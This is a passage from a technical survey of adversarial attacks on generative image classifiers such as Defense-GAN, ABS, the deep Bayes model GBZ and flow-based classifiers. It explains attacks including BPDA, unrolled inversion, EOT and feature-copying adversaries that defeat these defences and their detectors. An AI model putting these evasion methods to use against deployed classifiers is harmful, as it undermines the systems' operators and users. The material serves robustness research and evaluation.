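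To classify an image x, Defense-GAN looks for the code

z* = argmin ‖G(z) − x‖²

where argmin means the value of z that makes the expression smallest. It runs gradient descent from several random starting codes, typically 200 steps from each of ten, and keeps the code whose image is closest to x. It then passes the reconstruction G(z*) to an ordinary discriminative classifier C, which returns the label.

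Only the first half of this procedure is generative. Defense-GAN never compares how well different classes explain the image, so it is a purifier and not a generative classifier. It relies on the off-manifold conjecture, using the generator's range (the set of images that G can produce) in place of the manifold.

The result depends heavily on the quality of the search. With 100 steps from a single starting code, Samangouei and colleagues got only 70% accuracy on clean MNIST digits, and with 20 starting codes they got 99.7%. More steps do not always help. On adversarial images made with a substitute network, accuracy rose to 93.3% at 400 steps and fell to 90.8% at 1,600, because a long search starts to reproduce the perturbation too.

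### Why the search blocks the usual gradient

An attacker wants to know how a small change in x affects the loss of C. By the chain rule,

∇loss(x) = (∂z*/∂x)ᵀ · (∂G/∂z)ᵀ · ∇C

where ∇C is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image that C receives. Backpropagation easily computes the last two factors, since G and C are ordinary networks. The first factor is the change in the best code as the image changes. It has no ready formula, because z* comes out of a search.

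For ABS, the search optimises the class score itself, so the envelope theorem lets the attacker ignore the derivative of z* with respect to the image. Defense-GAN's search minimises the reconstruction error, but the label depends on the classifier C, and the loss of C need not be flat at z*. The image affects C only through z*, so an attacker who ignored this derivative would get a gradient of exactly zero.

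The obvious remedy is unrolling, which means differentiating through every step of the search. Samangouei and colleagues argued that this takes too much computation to be practical for long searches, but they still tested white-box attacks and gave the attacker the random starting codes as well. One was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Four MNIST classifiers protected by Defense-GAN kept accuracies of 92% to 99% under this attack, compared with 3% to 14% without the defence.

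Some of these numbers are signs that the gradients were failing. The Carlini–Wagner attack had no limit on the size of the perturbation, so it should have succeeded on nearly every image, yet Athalye and colleagues point out that it fooled the strongest model less than 5% of the time. A simpler attack, which takes a single gradient step within an L∞ limit of 0.3, should work at least as well when the attacker knows more about the defence. But one classifier kept 98.8% accuracy in the white-box setting and only 91% to 93% when the attacker computed the step on a substitute network.

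Samangouei and colleagues also found that this classifier's white-box accuracy rose from 94.7% to 98.8% as the search grew from 25 steps to 200, which they interpreted as greater robustness. But a longer search reconstructs clean images better too. Another of their classifiers rose from 92.7% to 98.6% accuracy on clean images over the same range. A longer search also makes the attacker differentiate through more steps, so the rise in white-box accuracy could also have come from worse gradients.

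### BPDA

Athalye and colleagues first tried the change of variables, searching over codes so that every candidate image lay inside the generator's range. The search started from the reconstruction of the original image and fooled C on every image, at an average distance of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for a network with no defence. These distances are the L2 length of the perturbation divided by the number of pixels, 784, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. The undivided L2 lengths are about 2.1 and 1.5.

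However, the real search stops at a slightly different code, so it changes such an image. That change was enough to make the attack fail against the actual defence.

Athalye and colleagues therefore turned to BPDA, replacing the search with the identity function when computing gradients. This lowered Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55% with a normalised distortion of at most 0.0051, or an L2 length of about 4.0. That budget is generous, at well over twice the average distance that fooled the undefended network and far above the 1.5 at which Schott and colleagues reported accuracy for ABS.

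BPDA assumes that x ≈ G(z*). Even where this holds exactly, its gradient can be wrong, because two functions can be equal at a point but have different slopes there. Suppose that images have two pixels and the generator can only produce images of the form (z, 0). The loss of C rises by 3 per unit of the first pixel and by 4 per unit of the second. The image (1, 0) is in the generator's range, so the search returns it unchanged.

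BPDA gives the gradient (3, 4) for this image, but the true gradient is (3, 0) because the search discards any change to the second pixel. A BPDA step of length 1 therefore moves the reconstruction by only 0.6. The step's change to the second pixel makes the perturbation larger without affecting the label.

The same holds for any linear generator, where the true gradient is the BPDA gradient projected onto the generator's range. Real generators are nonlinear, but the linear case still suggests that BPDA wastes more of its perturbation when the latent code has fewer dimensions, because the reconstruction can then move in fewer directions.

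### An attack inside the generator's range

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, went back to searching for adversarial images inside the range and made them survive the imperfect search. For a test image x, their attack looks for a code z that maximises

E( loss( C( G(z) + σu ) ) )   subject to   ‖G(z) − x‖ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

where u is a random direction of length 1 and σ sets the amount of noise. The loss is the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the true class. The budget is the one from the BPDA attack.

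Defense-GAN will not recover the attacker's exact code, so the attacker needs an image whose neighbours are also misclassified. The attack therefore uses EOT, averaging the loss at each step over 100 copies of the image with added pixel noise. This noise stands in for the search's errors, so the attacker can optimise z without running the search or differentiating through it.

The attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% on the 10,000 MNIST test images. The defence ran 20,000 search steps from each of 20 starting codes, as it had for the BPDA attack. With the original 200 steps and ten starting codes, its reconstructions vary more from one run to the next. In that setting, Jalal and colleagues tried six larger amounts of noise for each image and reduced its accuracy to 5%.

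A related experiment on photographs of faces suggests that the noise was important. Without adding noise, the researchers searched for pairs of nearly identical generated images that a gender classifier labelled differently. More than half of the valid pairs got different labels from the classifier alone, but none changed the answer of the complete defence. The researchers attributed this to the defence's imperfect latent search, as Athalye and colleagues had done.

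Jalal and colleagues also used such pairs for adversarial training on MNIST. At an L2 budget of 1.5, their network kept 96.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 89.9% for ordinary adversarial training. At a budget of 2.5, the figures were 95.2% and 76.1%. Such a small decline is odd for a network trained at 1.5. It could mean that the gradients had become less useful to the attack, and the reported tests all used PGD, which relies on gradients.

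The 3% result leaves little doubt that Defense-GAN is vulnerable at an L2 distance of 4.0, but it tells us less about smaller distances because the attack considers only images that the generator G can produce. If G can't draw the crossbar on someone's handwritten 7, every candidate lacks the crossbar, which adds to its distance from the original. An attack that can search outside G's range may find a closer adversarial image.

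### The inversion attack and the missing derivative

Chen and colleagues designed such an attack by estimating the missing factor, ∂z*/∂x. Their inversion attack looks for the image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + λ · max( 0, s_true(x′) − s_wrong(x′) )

where the two scores come from the complete defence, including the search. The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is positive while the true class is ahead and vanishes once the label changes. The attack uses a binary search to set the balance λ, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does.

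There is a classical way to get ∂z*/∂x, called implicit differentiation. Write l for the reconstruction error that the search minimises. At the minimum, the slope of l with respect to z is zero. If x changes slightly, z* has to move in such a way that the slope stays zero, and differentiating this condition gives

H · ∂z*/∂x + g = 0,   so   ∂z*/∂x = −H⁻¹g

Here H contains the second derivatives of l with respect to z, and g contains the mixed derivatives, which measure how the slope in z changes with x.

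Chen and colleagues considered this too slow, because the attacker has to invert H again after every change to the image. For a code of 32 numbers, H has only 32 rows, and most of the work is in computing its entries. The formula also assumes that the search has reached its minimum. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), who studied optimisation problems nested inside others in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, point out that the formula gives no control over the error when the search has not reached its minimum.

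Unrolling doesn't need an exact minimum. It treats the search as a long function made of identical steps,

z ← z − η · ∂l/∂z

and applies the chain rule to each of them. The result is the derivative of the code that the search actually returns. But a search of several hundred steps makes this expensive, and the gradient may vanish on the way back, as it does in recurrent neural networks.

### A worked example of unrolling

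An example with one pixel and a one-number code shows how quickly unrolling approaches the true derivative. Let l = (az − x)² with a = 2. The best code is z* = x/2, so the true derivative dz*/dx is 0.5. Implicit differentiation gives the same value, −g/H = 0.5, with H = 2a² = 8 and g = −2a = −4.

With a step size of 0.05, one step of gradient descent is

z ← z − 0.05 · (8z − 4x) = 0.6z + 0.2x

If the starting code does not depend on x, the derivative after one step is 0.20. Each further step multiplies the derivative by 0.6 and adds 0.2, which gives 0.32, 0.39, 0.44 and, after five steps, 0.46, or 92% of the true value.

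A few unrolled steps do much worse if the generator barely responds to the code. With a = 0.2, the true derivative is 5, because the code has to move a long way to follow a small change in the image, but five steps of the same size give only 0.10. A short unrolled chain can miss nearly all the movement in such directions unless the steps are larger.

### Backtracking and Theorem 1

Chen and colleagues first run the full search with the optimiser Adam to find z*. From z*, they take five steps of gradient ascent, which make the reconstruction worse, and then five steps of descent to improve it again. To keep the chain short, they differentiate only through the five descent steps.

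The attacker uses a trial run to choose the size of these steps, looking for one that raises the reconstruction error as much as possible on the way out but still brings it back to almost its old value. Chen and colleagues prefer large steps because the path then covers more of the error surface and should capture more information about the image. The detour would make no difference in the one-pixel example, because every step has the same slope wherever it starts. Five descent steps that started exactly at z* would not move the code, but their derivative would still be 0.46. For a real generator, the slope varies with the code, so the detour changes the estimate.

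Their Theorem 1 extends the pattern in the example to codes of any length. There, the derivative after K steps consists of the first K terms of the series 0.2 · (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …), whose total is 0.5. In general,

∂z*/∂x = B + BA + BA² + …

For plain gradient descent, A is the identity matrix minus ηH, and B is −ηg. The theorem shows that backtracking gives approximately the first few terms of this series if the search found the optimum, η times the norm of H is at most 1, and the ascent steps stay close to z*.

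The theorem doesn't bound the terms that the attack leaves out. Shaban and colleagues, whose work inspired part of the proof, do bound the resulting error, which shrinks exponentially with the number of unrolled steps if l curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction around the solution. This condition may not hold with a deep generator, because l may be almost flat in some directions, as in the example with a = 0.2.

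Shaban and colleagues also prove that optimisation with a truncated gradient can reach an exact stationary point, even with a single unrolled step. One condition is that the variable's direct effect on the objective must not too strongly oppose its effect through the inner search. In the inversion attack, x′ has a direct effect through the distortion term, which pulls the image back towards the original. The stronger guarantee therefore doesn't automatically apply, and the evidence that the attack works is mainly experimental.

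### Two starting points and an encoder

The inversion attack runs once from the original image and once from an adversarial image inside the generator's range, and keeps the result closer to the original. It therefore includes a version of the earlier latent-space search, but the second run can move outside the range.

Whenever x′ changes, the attacker has to find z* again. To speed this up, Chen and colleagues train an encoder in advance to predict a code from an image. They make the training images by running the generator on random blends of two codes. The search then starts from the encoder's prediction. They don't use the prediction in place of z* because it is less accurate and would distort the gradient.

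The encoder cut the search from 300 steps to 150 for Defense-GAN and from 350 to 200 for ABS. Chen and colleagues count this as an advantage over BPDA. But BPDA also needs one search per update, so an attacker could use the same encoder with it. The advantage over NES is clearer, because NES, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from random perturbations, had to run 50 searches per update.

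### Results on Defense-GAN

Chen and colleagues compared the three attacks on 100 images from each of two simple tasks, telling 3s from 5s in MNIST and planes from horses in CIFAR-10. At the same distortion, the inversion attack left Defense-GAN with lower accuracy than BPDA or NES on both tasks. The table gives the mean L2 distortion on MNIST for three lengths of latent code, including results for ABS. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the distances are twice what they would be on a 0-to-1 scale.

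| Defence | Attack | 8 dimensions | 16 dimensions | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | Inversion attack | 5.76 | 5.64 | 5.57 |
| Defense-GAN | BPDA | 11.60 | 9.24 | 7.13 |
| ABS | Inversion attack | 4.85 | 4.14 | 3.90 |
| ABS | BPDA (Latent Descent) | 6.16 | 5.65 | 5.34 |

Against Defense-GAN, BPDA needed twice the distortion of the inversion attack when the generator had 8 latent dimensions, but only 28% more when it had 32. This is expected from the projection argument, because a longer latent code lets the reconstruction follow more of the changes that BPDA makes. Chen and colleagues suspect that BPDA worked as well as it did for Athalye and colleagues because the generator in that experiment had 128 latent dimensions.

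The distances for the inversion attack hardly change with the length of the code. An evaluator with only the BPDA results would conclude that shortening the code from 32 numbers to 8 made Defense-GAN over 60% harder to fool.

On the 0-to-1 scale, 5.57 is about 2.8, well below the 4.0 that the two earlier attacks allowed. The comparison is rough because the images here are 32 by 32 pixels and there are only two classes, so the attacker has a single wrong label to aim for. The distances could be smaller if the attacker could choose among nine wrong digits. With 100 images per task, the difference between 5.76 and 5.57 may be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain the much larger gap to BPDA.

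### Why the attack also wins on ABS

The inversion attack reduced the distortion for ABS by 21% to 27%. This is puzzling at first because the attack's main innovation is estimating ∂z*/∂x, and this derivative has no effect on an ABS score at an exact optimum. Perfect unrolling would therefore give the same gradient as the envelope formula.

As the code gets longer, the gap between the attacks narrows for Defense-GAN but widens slightly for ABS, where BPDA's extra distortion grows from 27% with 8 dimensions to 37% with 32. The reconstruction's inability to follow the image therefore can't explain the advantage on ABS in the same way.

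The baseline is a likelier explanation. For ABS, the attack that Chen and colleagues call BPDA is an adapted version of Latent Descent, which does not follow the gradient of the scores. An attack that follows this gradient avoids the wasted movement even if its estimate of ∂z*/∂x contributes nothing. The second starting point, inside the generator's range, could also help.

∂z*/∂x may also matter because a search of a few hundred steps doesn't reach the exact optimum. The slope of the score with respect to the code is then small but not zero, so the attacker gains something by knowing how the code will move. The published comparison does not separate these explanations, because it only compares complete attacks. Running the inversion attack on ABS with ∂z*/∂x set to zero would isolate the contribution of that gradient, and running it from only one starting point would isolate the contribution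 of using several.

### Holes in the latent space

Chen and colleagues then examined the reconstructions that the search returned for their adversarial images. Defense-GAN is meant to return normal-looking digits, but many of the reconstructions were ambiguous shapes that belonged to no class and that C could easily mislabel. The researchers attribute these shapes to "holes" in the latent space, which are codes that G turns into images unlike the training data.

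ABS has a related problem, which gets worse as the code gets longer. With 8 dimensions, the VAEs for 3s and 5s could not reproduce each other's digits well, but with 32 dimensions they could. These out-of-domain reconstructions explain why the distances for ABS fall from 4.85 to 3.90 with the longer code, and why a more powerful generative model can make this kind of classifier less robust.

They tried one repair on each defence. For Defense-GAN, they added a penalty to the search that made the numbers in the code look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian, the distribution used to train the generator. The generator still produced images unlike the data. For ABS, they penalised codes whose probability density, estimated from the training set, fell below a high threshold, but robustness did not improve significantly. They concluded that holes are everywhere in the latent spaces of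 ordinary GANs and VAEs and are hard to detect.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this from a GAN. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, consider data that fall into separate pieces, such as one piece per class, and a continuous generator whose codes come from a single Gaussian. If the code moves steadily from one that produces a 3 to one that produces a 5, the image changes continuously, so it must leave the set of 3s before it reaches the set of 5s.

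That would be harmless if the images in between were extremely rare, but Jang and colleagues prove a stronger result. Under their assumptions about noise and the distance between classes, when the codes come from fewer Gaussians than the data have pieces, there is a density threshold at which the regions of likely data are separate for each class but the regions of likely generator output are not. Some images that are very unlikely under the real data distribution therefore have a density above the threshold under the generator. Penalising unusual codes does not necessarily remove these images, which may help to explain why the repair to Defense-GAN failed.

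They demonstrated the effect on three artificial two-dimensional datasets: interlocking half-moons, spirals and concentric circles. They moved points 0.2 off the data curves and measured how far from the original point the latent search ended up. On the half-moons, this distance averaged 0.65 with a generator that ignored the classes and 0.15 with one that had a Gaussian for each class. The improvements were similar on the other two datasets. Part of the gain came from better starting points, since a search that begins near the wrong class can get stuck there.

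Nobody optimised these perturbations against the search, and photographs are far more complicated than curves in a plane. ABS goes further than one Gaussian per class by giving each class its own VAE, but with 32 latent dimensions its VAEs still learned to draw each other's digits. Separating the classes removes the forced connections between them but doesn't stop a flexible generator from producing images outside its own class. Chen and colleagues suggest limiting the generator's power, for example by matching the length of the latent code to the data's true number of dimensions, but leave this to future work.

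### Comparison with adversarial training

Despite these weaknesses, Chen and colleagues found that both Defense-GAN and ABS protect about as well as the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. This is consistent with the 3% accuracy under the latent-space attack, since an adversarially trained network may also fail badly at an L2 distance of 4.0 on MNIST. However, the measured distances are upper bounds for both kinds of defence. PGD is well suited to an ordinary network, whereas attacks on latent searches improved greatly within two years and could improve again, so the comparison may still overstate the relative robustness of the generative defences.

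Even at equal robustness, Defense-GAN requires far more computation than an adversarially trained network, because it needs thousands of gradient steps to label an image that the network labels in one pass. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal et al., 2022) later examined a range of newer defences that also run an optimisation before classifying. None was significantly more robust than defences without this step, and some weakened the network they were supposed to protect.

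## Deep Bayes and the attack on its decisive term

ABS and Defense-GAN are hard to attack partly because they search for a latent code before they classify. Deep Bayes, a family of generative classifiers that Li and colleagues presented in 2019, uses a trained encoder instead, so an attacker can differentiate every step from the image to the label. PGD still did poorly against GBZ, the most robust member of the family, and several checks for gradient masking showed no sign of it. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues cut GBZ's accuracy to below 5% by attacking only one of the four terms in its score.

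### How GBZ scores a class

Li and colleagues compared seven ways of connecting an image x, a label y and a latent code z. GBZ assumes

p(x, z, y) = p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z)

In this model, the code comes from a standard Gaussian, one decoder turns it into an image, and another turns it into a label. The image and the label have no direct connection, so any dependence between them must pass through the code. The B in the model's name stands for this bottleneck.

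To score class k for an image x, GBZ goes through five steps:

1. The encoder takes x and k and returns a Gaussian distribution of codes, q(z|x, k).
2. GBZ draws ten codes from this distribution.
3. The two decoders turn each code into a reconstructed image and a predicted label.
4. Each code gets a score: −(reconstruction error) − (label cross-entropy) + log p(z) − log q(z|x, k).
5. GBZ exponentiates the ten scores, averages them and takes the logarithm.

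The reconstruction error is the squared distance between x and the reconstructed image. The label cross-entropy is −log p(k|z), which is large when the label decoder gives class k a low probability.

If the encoder's distribution matched the true distribution of codes, every code would get the same score and one draw would be enough, but with an imperfect encoder the scores vary. The MNIST codes have 64 numbers, so the last term alone has a standard deviation of about 5.7 between draws, and the other terms offset this only as far as the encoder is accurate. The averaging in step 5 also favours codes that happen to score high. If one code scores 5 points more than each of the other nine, it gets 94% of the weight, and both the class score and its gradient depend almost entirely on that code.

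On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, two models related to GBZ that worked on pixels classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly. Li and colleagues therefore used pixels only for an easier task, telling planes from frogs. For all ten classes, they put GBZ on top of VGG16, an ordinary discriminative network with 93.6% accuracy. GBZ then takes features from one of VGG16's inner layers as input instead of the image, and its reconstruction error compares features. Clean accuracy stayed at around 90% with both layers they tried, the ninth convolutional layer (CONV9) and a later, fully connected layer (FC1). They argued that distances between such features match human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do.

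### The KL-divergence detector

Deep Bayes can also reject an image instead of labelling it. Li and colleagues tested two detectors that reject images with a low likelihood and one that uses only the class probabilities. The last detector stores, for each class, the average p̄ of the probabilities that the classifier returns for training images of that class. It rejects a new image with probabilities p if the divergence KL(p̄ ‖ p) is above a threshold, where p̄ is the average for the predicted class. They set the threshold to reject 5% of clean images.

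Suppose there are two classes and the average for the predicted class is (0.97, 0.03). An image with probabilities (0.6, 0.4) has a divergence of 0.39, and one with (0.999999, 0.000001) has a divergence of 0.28. The detector can therefore reject predictions that are either too confident or not confident enough, which makes it well suited to catching standard attacks. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the Carlini–Wagner attack stops very close to the decision boundary, while PGD tends to produce abnormally high confidence. On MNIST the detector caught 90% to 92% of the PGD examples that fooled GBZ.

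### The case against gradient masking

Under PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.3, GBZ kept about 31% accuracy on MNIST, while the other three generative versions of deep Bayes kept less than 10%. To test whether gradient masking explained GBZ's higher accuracy, Li and colleagues tried attacks that don't use its gradients.

For the transfer attacks, the researchers trained ordinary convolutional networks to imitate GBZ, attacked these substitutes, and tested the resulting images on GBZ. One substitute learned from GBZ's probabilities on the training set, and the other learned only from the labels that GBZ returned for 64,000 queries. They also ran SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the class scores.

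| Attack on GBZ (MNIST, L∞ budget 0.3) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| SPSA | 79% |
| PGD on a substitute trained on labels | 67% |
| PGD on a substitute trained on probabilities | 51% |
| PGD with exact gradients | 31% |
| PGD with exact gradients and momentum | 5% |

The pattern was the same for planes and frogs, where SPSA at a budget of 0.05 left 95% accuracy and PGD left 84%. Because exact gradients always made the attack stronger, Li and colleagues judged that masking was unlikely to explain the robustness. They did not claim that GBZ would resist every possible attack.

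### What the checks could not rule out

If a gradient-free attack beats PGD, the gradients are almost certainly misleading. If PGD wins, the gradients contain some useful information, but both attacks could still be much weaker than the best possible attack. The comparison is only informative if the gradient-free attack works properly on the model.

There is good reason to doubt that SPSA did, because GBZ draws its codes at random. In this experiment, SPSA made each estimate by comparing the scores of two images that differed by 0.02 at every pixel and dividing the difference in score by 0.02. If each score has a random error of about 1, each estimate has an error of about 71, and averaging 2,000 of them still leaves an error of about 1.6 at every pixel.

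On models without this problem, SPSA comes much closer to PGD. Uesato and colleagues found that the two attacks were about equally strong on almost every image against adversarially trained networks. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD for its strongest model. The gap of nearly 50 points for GBZ suggests that SPSA was failing.

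Transfer attacks are weak evidence for a different reason. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. Their success also depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target. Li and colleagues used two discriminative substitutes, but their appendix shows that adversarial examples transfer poorly between discriminative and generative models and fairly well from one generative classifier to another.

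Transferring examples from a more similar model would have given a different result. PGD examples that had fooled GFZ, another generative version of deep Bayes, reduced GBZ's accuracy to 28.6%, about the same as when PGD attacked GBZ directly. The comparison slightly favors the transfer attack because it excludes the roughly 8% of images on which PGD failed to fool GFZ. Even so, the transfer attack should not have come so close to the direct attack, because it never used GBZ's gradients.

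The original results contain other warning signs. Adding momentum to PGD, a small change, lowered GBZ's accuracy from 31% to 5%. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no cap on distortion, left GBZ with 66.6% accuracy on MNIST even when weighted almost entirely towards misclassification. As Carlini and colleagues note, an attack without a cap can always turn the image into a real example of another class. On CIFAR-10, PGD with momentum left the CONV9 version with 22.6% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.2, where noise makes most images unrecognisable to people.

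Li and colleagues designed an adaptive attack that accounted for the random codes by summing the loss over ten draws. It lowered GBZ's accuracy on MNIST from 57.4% to 35.5% at a budget of 0.2, so ignoring the randomness had made the classifier look considerably more robust. When they added a penalty for triggering the KL detector, accuracy rose to 45%, and the detector still caught 91.5% of the successful examples. They concluded that an attacker could not beat the classifier and the detector together.

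### Finding the decisive term

Tramèr and colleagues first noted that the defence was complex, with three networks, four score terms, heavy randomness and a detector. The original attacks had not brought accuracy to zero even with very large budgets, which they took as a sign that those attacks were inadequate. They guessed that the four terms were unlikely to matter equally, and that attacking the most important one might be easier and sufficient. They also expected that an attack on the classifier would need only slight changes to fool the detector.

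More PGD steps and more random codes didn't help the attack. Random perturbations with many restarts, a crude method, brought GBZ's accuracy on MNIST below 50% after a few thousand tries, whereas SPSA had left it at 79%.

The noise itself mattered little. GBZ's scores varied so much between draws that it misclassified even unchanged test images 5% to 10% of the time. (Li and colleagues reported an error of about 3% on clean digits, and neither paper explains the difference.) An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until GBZ made a mistake. If each submission has an independent 5% chance of an error, 14 submissions are more likely than not to produce one. Drawing more codes would fix this but slow down classification.

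Tramèr and colleagues wanted adversarial examples that worked reliably, so they compared the four terms for the true class with those for the wrong classes. Three terms hardly varied between classes, and only the label cross-entropy made a real difference to the decision.

A possible reason is that all classes in GBZ share one image decoder. If the codes for a wrong class reproduce the image about as well as those for the true class, the reconstruction errors cancel out when GBZ compares the two classes, and the label decoder decides between them. An encoder followed by a label decoder is very similar to an ordinary discriminative classifier, so the generative parts would then contribute little to GBZ's choice of label. In ABS, each class has its own decoder, and the reconstruction error largely determines the result.

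The new attack used standard PGD to maximise the label cross-entropy for the true class. To handle the randomness, it drew 100 codes at each step instead of ten, which is a form of EOT. Tramèr and colleagues then tested the adversarial images on the original ten-code classifier. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST (L∞ budget of 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (L∞ budget of 8/255).

On MNIST this was barely lower than the 5% that PGD with momentum had already reached. The improvement was much larger on CIFAR-10. The budget of 8/255 is about 0.031. In the original evaluation, PGD had left the CONV9 version with 38.3% accuracy at 0.02 and 24.2% at 0.05. Although the attack was not designed to evade the KL detector, the detector caught only 20% of the adversarial images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

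### Feature adversaries

To evade the detector more reliably, Tramèr and colleagues first tried to minimise the KL divergence directly. This was slow, because every step needed the scores of all ten classes, and it didn't work. They then turned to feature adversaries, which Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, had introduced. Instead of aiming for a wrong label, the attacker picks a clean image x_t from another class and looks for the image x′ that minimises

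‖φ(x′) − φ(x_t)‖²   subject to   ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where φ(x) stands for the features that the network computes for x at some inner layer. The altered image still looks like x to a person, but inside the network it resembles x_t.

Sabour and colleagues tested this on several ordinary networks, including a relative of VGG16, with 100 random pairs of images and a budget of 10/255. In 97% to 100% of cases, the network gave the altered image the label of x_t, although the attack did not use the labels. They also fitted a Gaussian model to the features of natural images similar to x_t. The copied features were about as likely under this model as those of real images, so a defence that looks for unusual features would struggle to detect the attack.

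Tramèr and colleagues first applied the idea to the output of GBZ's label decoder, making it match the output for a clean image of another class. On CIFAR-10 this fooled the classifier and the detector together 99% of the time. They then tried a simpler attack they had overlooked, copying the VGG16 features, and it succeeded every time.

If the copied features matched exactly, GBZ would produce the same distribution of codes, all four score terms, class probabilities and detector divergence for the altered image as for x_t. The attacker doesn't have to differentiate through the encoder or the decoders, or average over random codes, because all of the randomness comes after the features.

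The MNIST version works directly on pixels and offers no such shortcut. Each adversarial image fooled both the classifier and the detector with a probability of 90%. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that randomness caused the remaining failures, since GBZ also misclassified clean images about 10% of the time. To check, they fixed the random seed, which did not affect accuracy on clean images. PGD on the label cross-entropy, stopping as soon as the image also got past the detector, then succeeded every time. This confirms that randomness caused the remaining failures, but does not show whether some images could fool the original, random version nearly every time.

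### The generative model or the VGG features?

The 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 is little evidence about GBZ itself. VGG16 had no protection against adversarial examples, and once an attacker has copied another image's features, no classifier that uses only those features can tell the two images apart. Li and colleagues had warned of a similar possibility, that an attacker might find a small perturbation that also brings an image close to the wrong class in feature space.

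The generative part did not make up for the weak features, and it may have made the combined system look safer than it was. At a budget of 0.02, PGD left 38.3% accuracy with GBZ on the CONV9 features but only 3.0% with a discriminative classifier from the same family on the same features. Much of that advantage must have existed because GBZ's score was hard to attack, since a different attack with a slightly larger budget eliminated it.

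On MNIST, the weakness can't come from VGG16. The result there is evidence against GBZ's design, in which the label decoder determines most decisions, but it doesn't necessarily apply to classifiers without such a term. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether their attacks would work on ABS.

The pixel-based classifier for planes and frogs would be a better test of generative modelling on natural images, but Tramèr and colleagues did not attack it. The detector-aware attack by Li and colleagues gives some indication of its robustness. At a budget of 0.1, the attack fooled GBZ on about 40% of the images, and a likelihood-based detector caught only around 6% of these. Li and colleagues suspected that the attack had found a "hole" near the model's manifold, where the model assigns too high a density. Such a hole is a fault in the generative model, and better features might or might not remove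 it.

Replacing VGG16 with an adversarially trained network would help separate the two explanations, because it is hard to make such a network represent one image like another. GBZ would then have to do better than an ordinary classifier on the same features to show that the generative part adds robustness.

Later work still combines VGG features with a VAE. In *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024) used GBZ with CONV9 features as a baseline and reported that their classifier was much more robust. They measured robust accuracy only with a single-step attack and 30 steps of PGD, and didn't cite the 2020 attack on GBZ. Their classifier receives the original image as well as the features, so copying the features alone might not fool it. An attacker would have to find out which of the two inputs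 determines the label.

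## Flow and score-based classifiers with computable likelihoods

The latent searches in ABS and Defense-GAN and the random codes in GBZ make it hard to tell how much of the measured robustness came from the generative model itself. Normalising flows and score-based models allow a cleaner test because they compute the likelihood of an image under each class without a search, and an attacker can compute the gradient of that likelihood. Classifiers of both kinds failed completely under attack on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

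### How a normalising flow computes a likelihood

A normalising flow is a network f that turns an image x into a code z = f(x) with as many numbers as the image. Running the network backwards recovers x exactly from z. Training makes the codes of real images resemble draws from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian.

The density of an image differs from the density of its code, because the network stretches some regions of space and squeezes others. The change-of-variables formula corrects for this:

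log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J|

J is the matrix of derivatives of f at x, and its determinant measures how much f expands volume near x. Suppose an image has a single pixel and f halves the pixel's value. An image with value 1 gets the code 0.5, where a standard Gaussian has density 0.352. The determinant is 0.5, so p(1) is 0.352 × 0.5 = 0.176. This matches the density at 1 of a Gaussian with standard deviation 2, which becomes a standard Gaussian when its values are halved.

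Computing the determinant directly would be slow for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values. Flows therefore use layers whose determinants are easy to compute. A coupling layer splits its input in two, leaves the first half unchanged, and scales and shifts the second half by amounts computed from the first. Its log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scaling factors.

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, built classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 from a flow called Glow. In the basic version, each class has its own Gaussian in the space of codes, with mean μ. All classes share the network f, so the determinant cancels when the classifier compares two of them. If the Gaussians also have the same variance σ², the comparison between classes a and b becomes

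log p(x|a) − log p(x|b) = (μ_a − μ_b) · f(x) / σ² + constant

This last step does not appear in the paper, but it follows from the definitions. An ordinary network also ends with a weighted sum of features, so attacking either classifier is much the same task. The generative model affects the label only by shaping the features that f computes.

### What a label adds to the likelihood

Researchers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension, the number of bits needed to encode an image using the model, divided by the number of pixel values. Lower numbers mean higher likelihoods. The CIFAR-10 flows needed about 3.5 bits per dimension, or nearly 11,000 bits for an image. Knowing which of the ten classes an image belongs to can save at most 3.3 of those bits.

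Training for likelihood alone therefore does little to make a model separate the classes, and the basic flow labelled only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Fetaya and colleagues raised this to 83.2% by adding a heavily weighted classification loss. A version that also confined the class information to a small part of the code reached 84.0%. Both had slightly worse likelihoods than the basic flow. The problem also occurs outside flows. Adding the same kind of loss to a version of PixelCNN raised its accuracy from 25.5% to 85.8% but also worsened its likelihood.

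The label's small contribution to the likelihood also limits what a likelihood-based detector can do. For the classifier to be 99.999% certain, the log-likelihood under the correct class has to be only about 14 nats (20 bits) higher than under the others. Log-likelihoods vary by much more than this between ordinary images, so an image paired with the wrong label does not stand out, even when the classifier is almost certain that the label is wrong.

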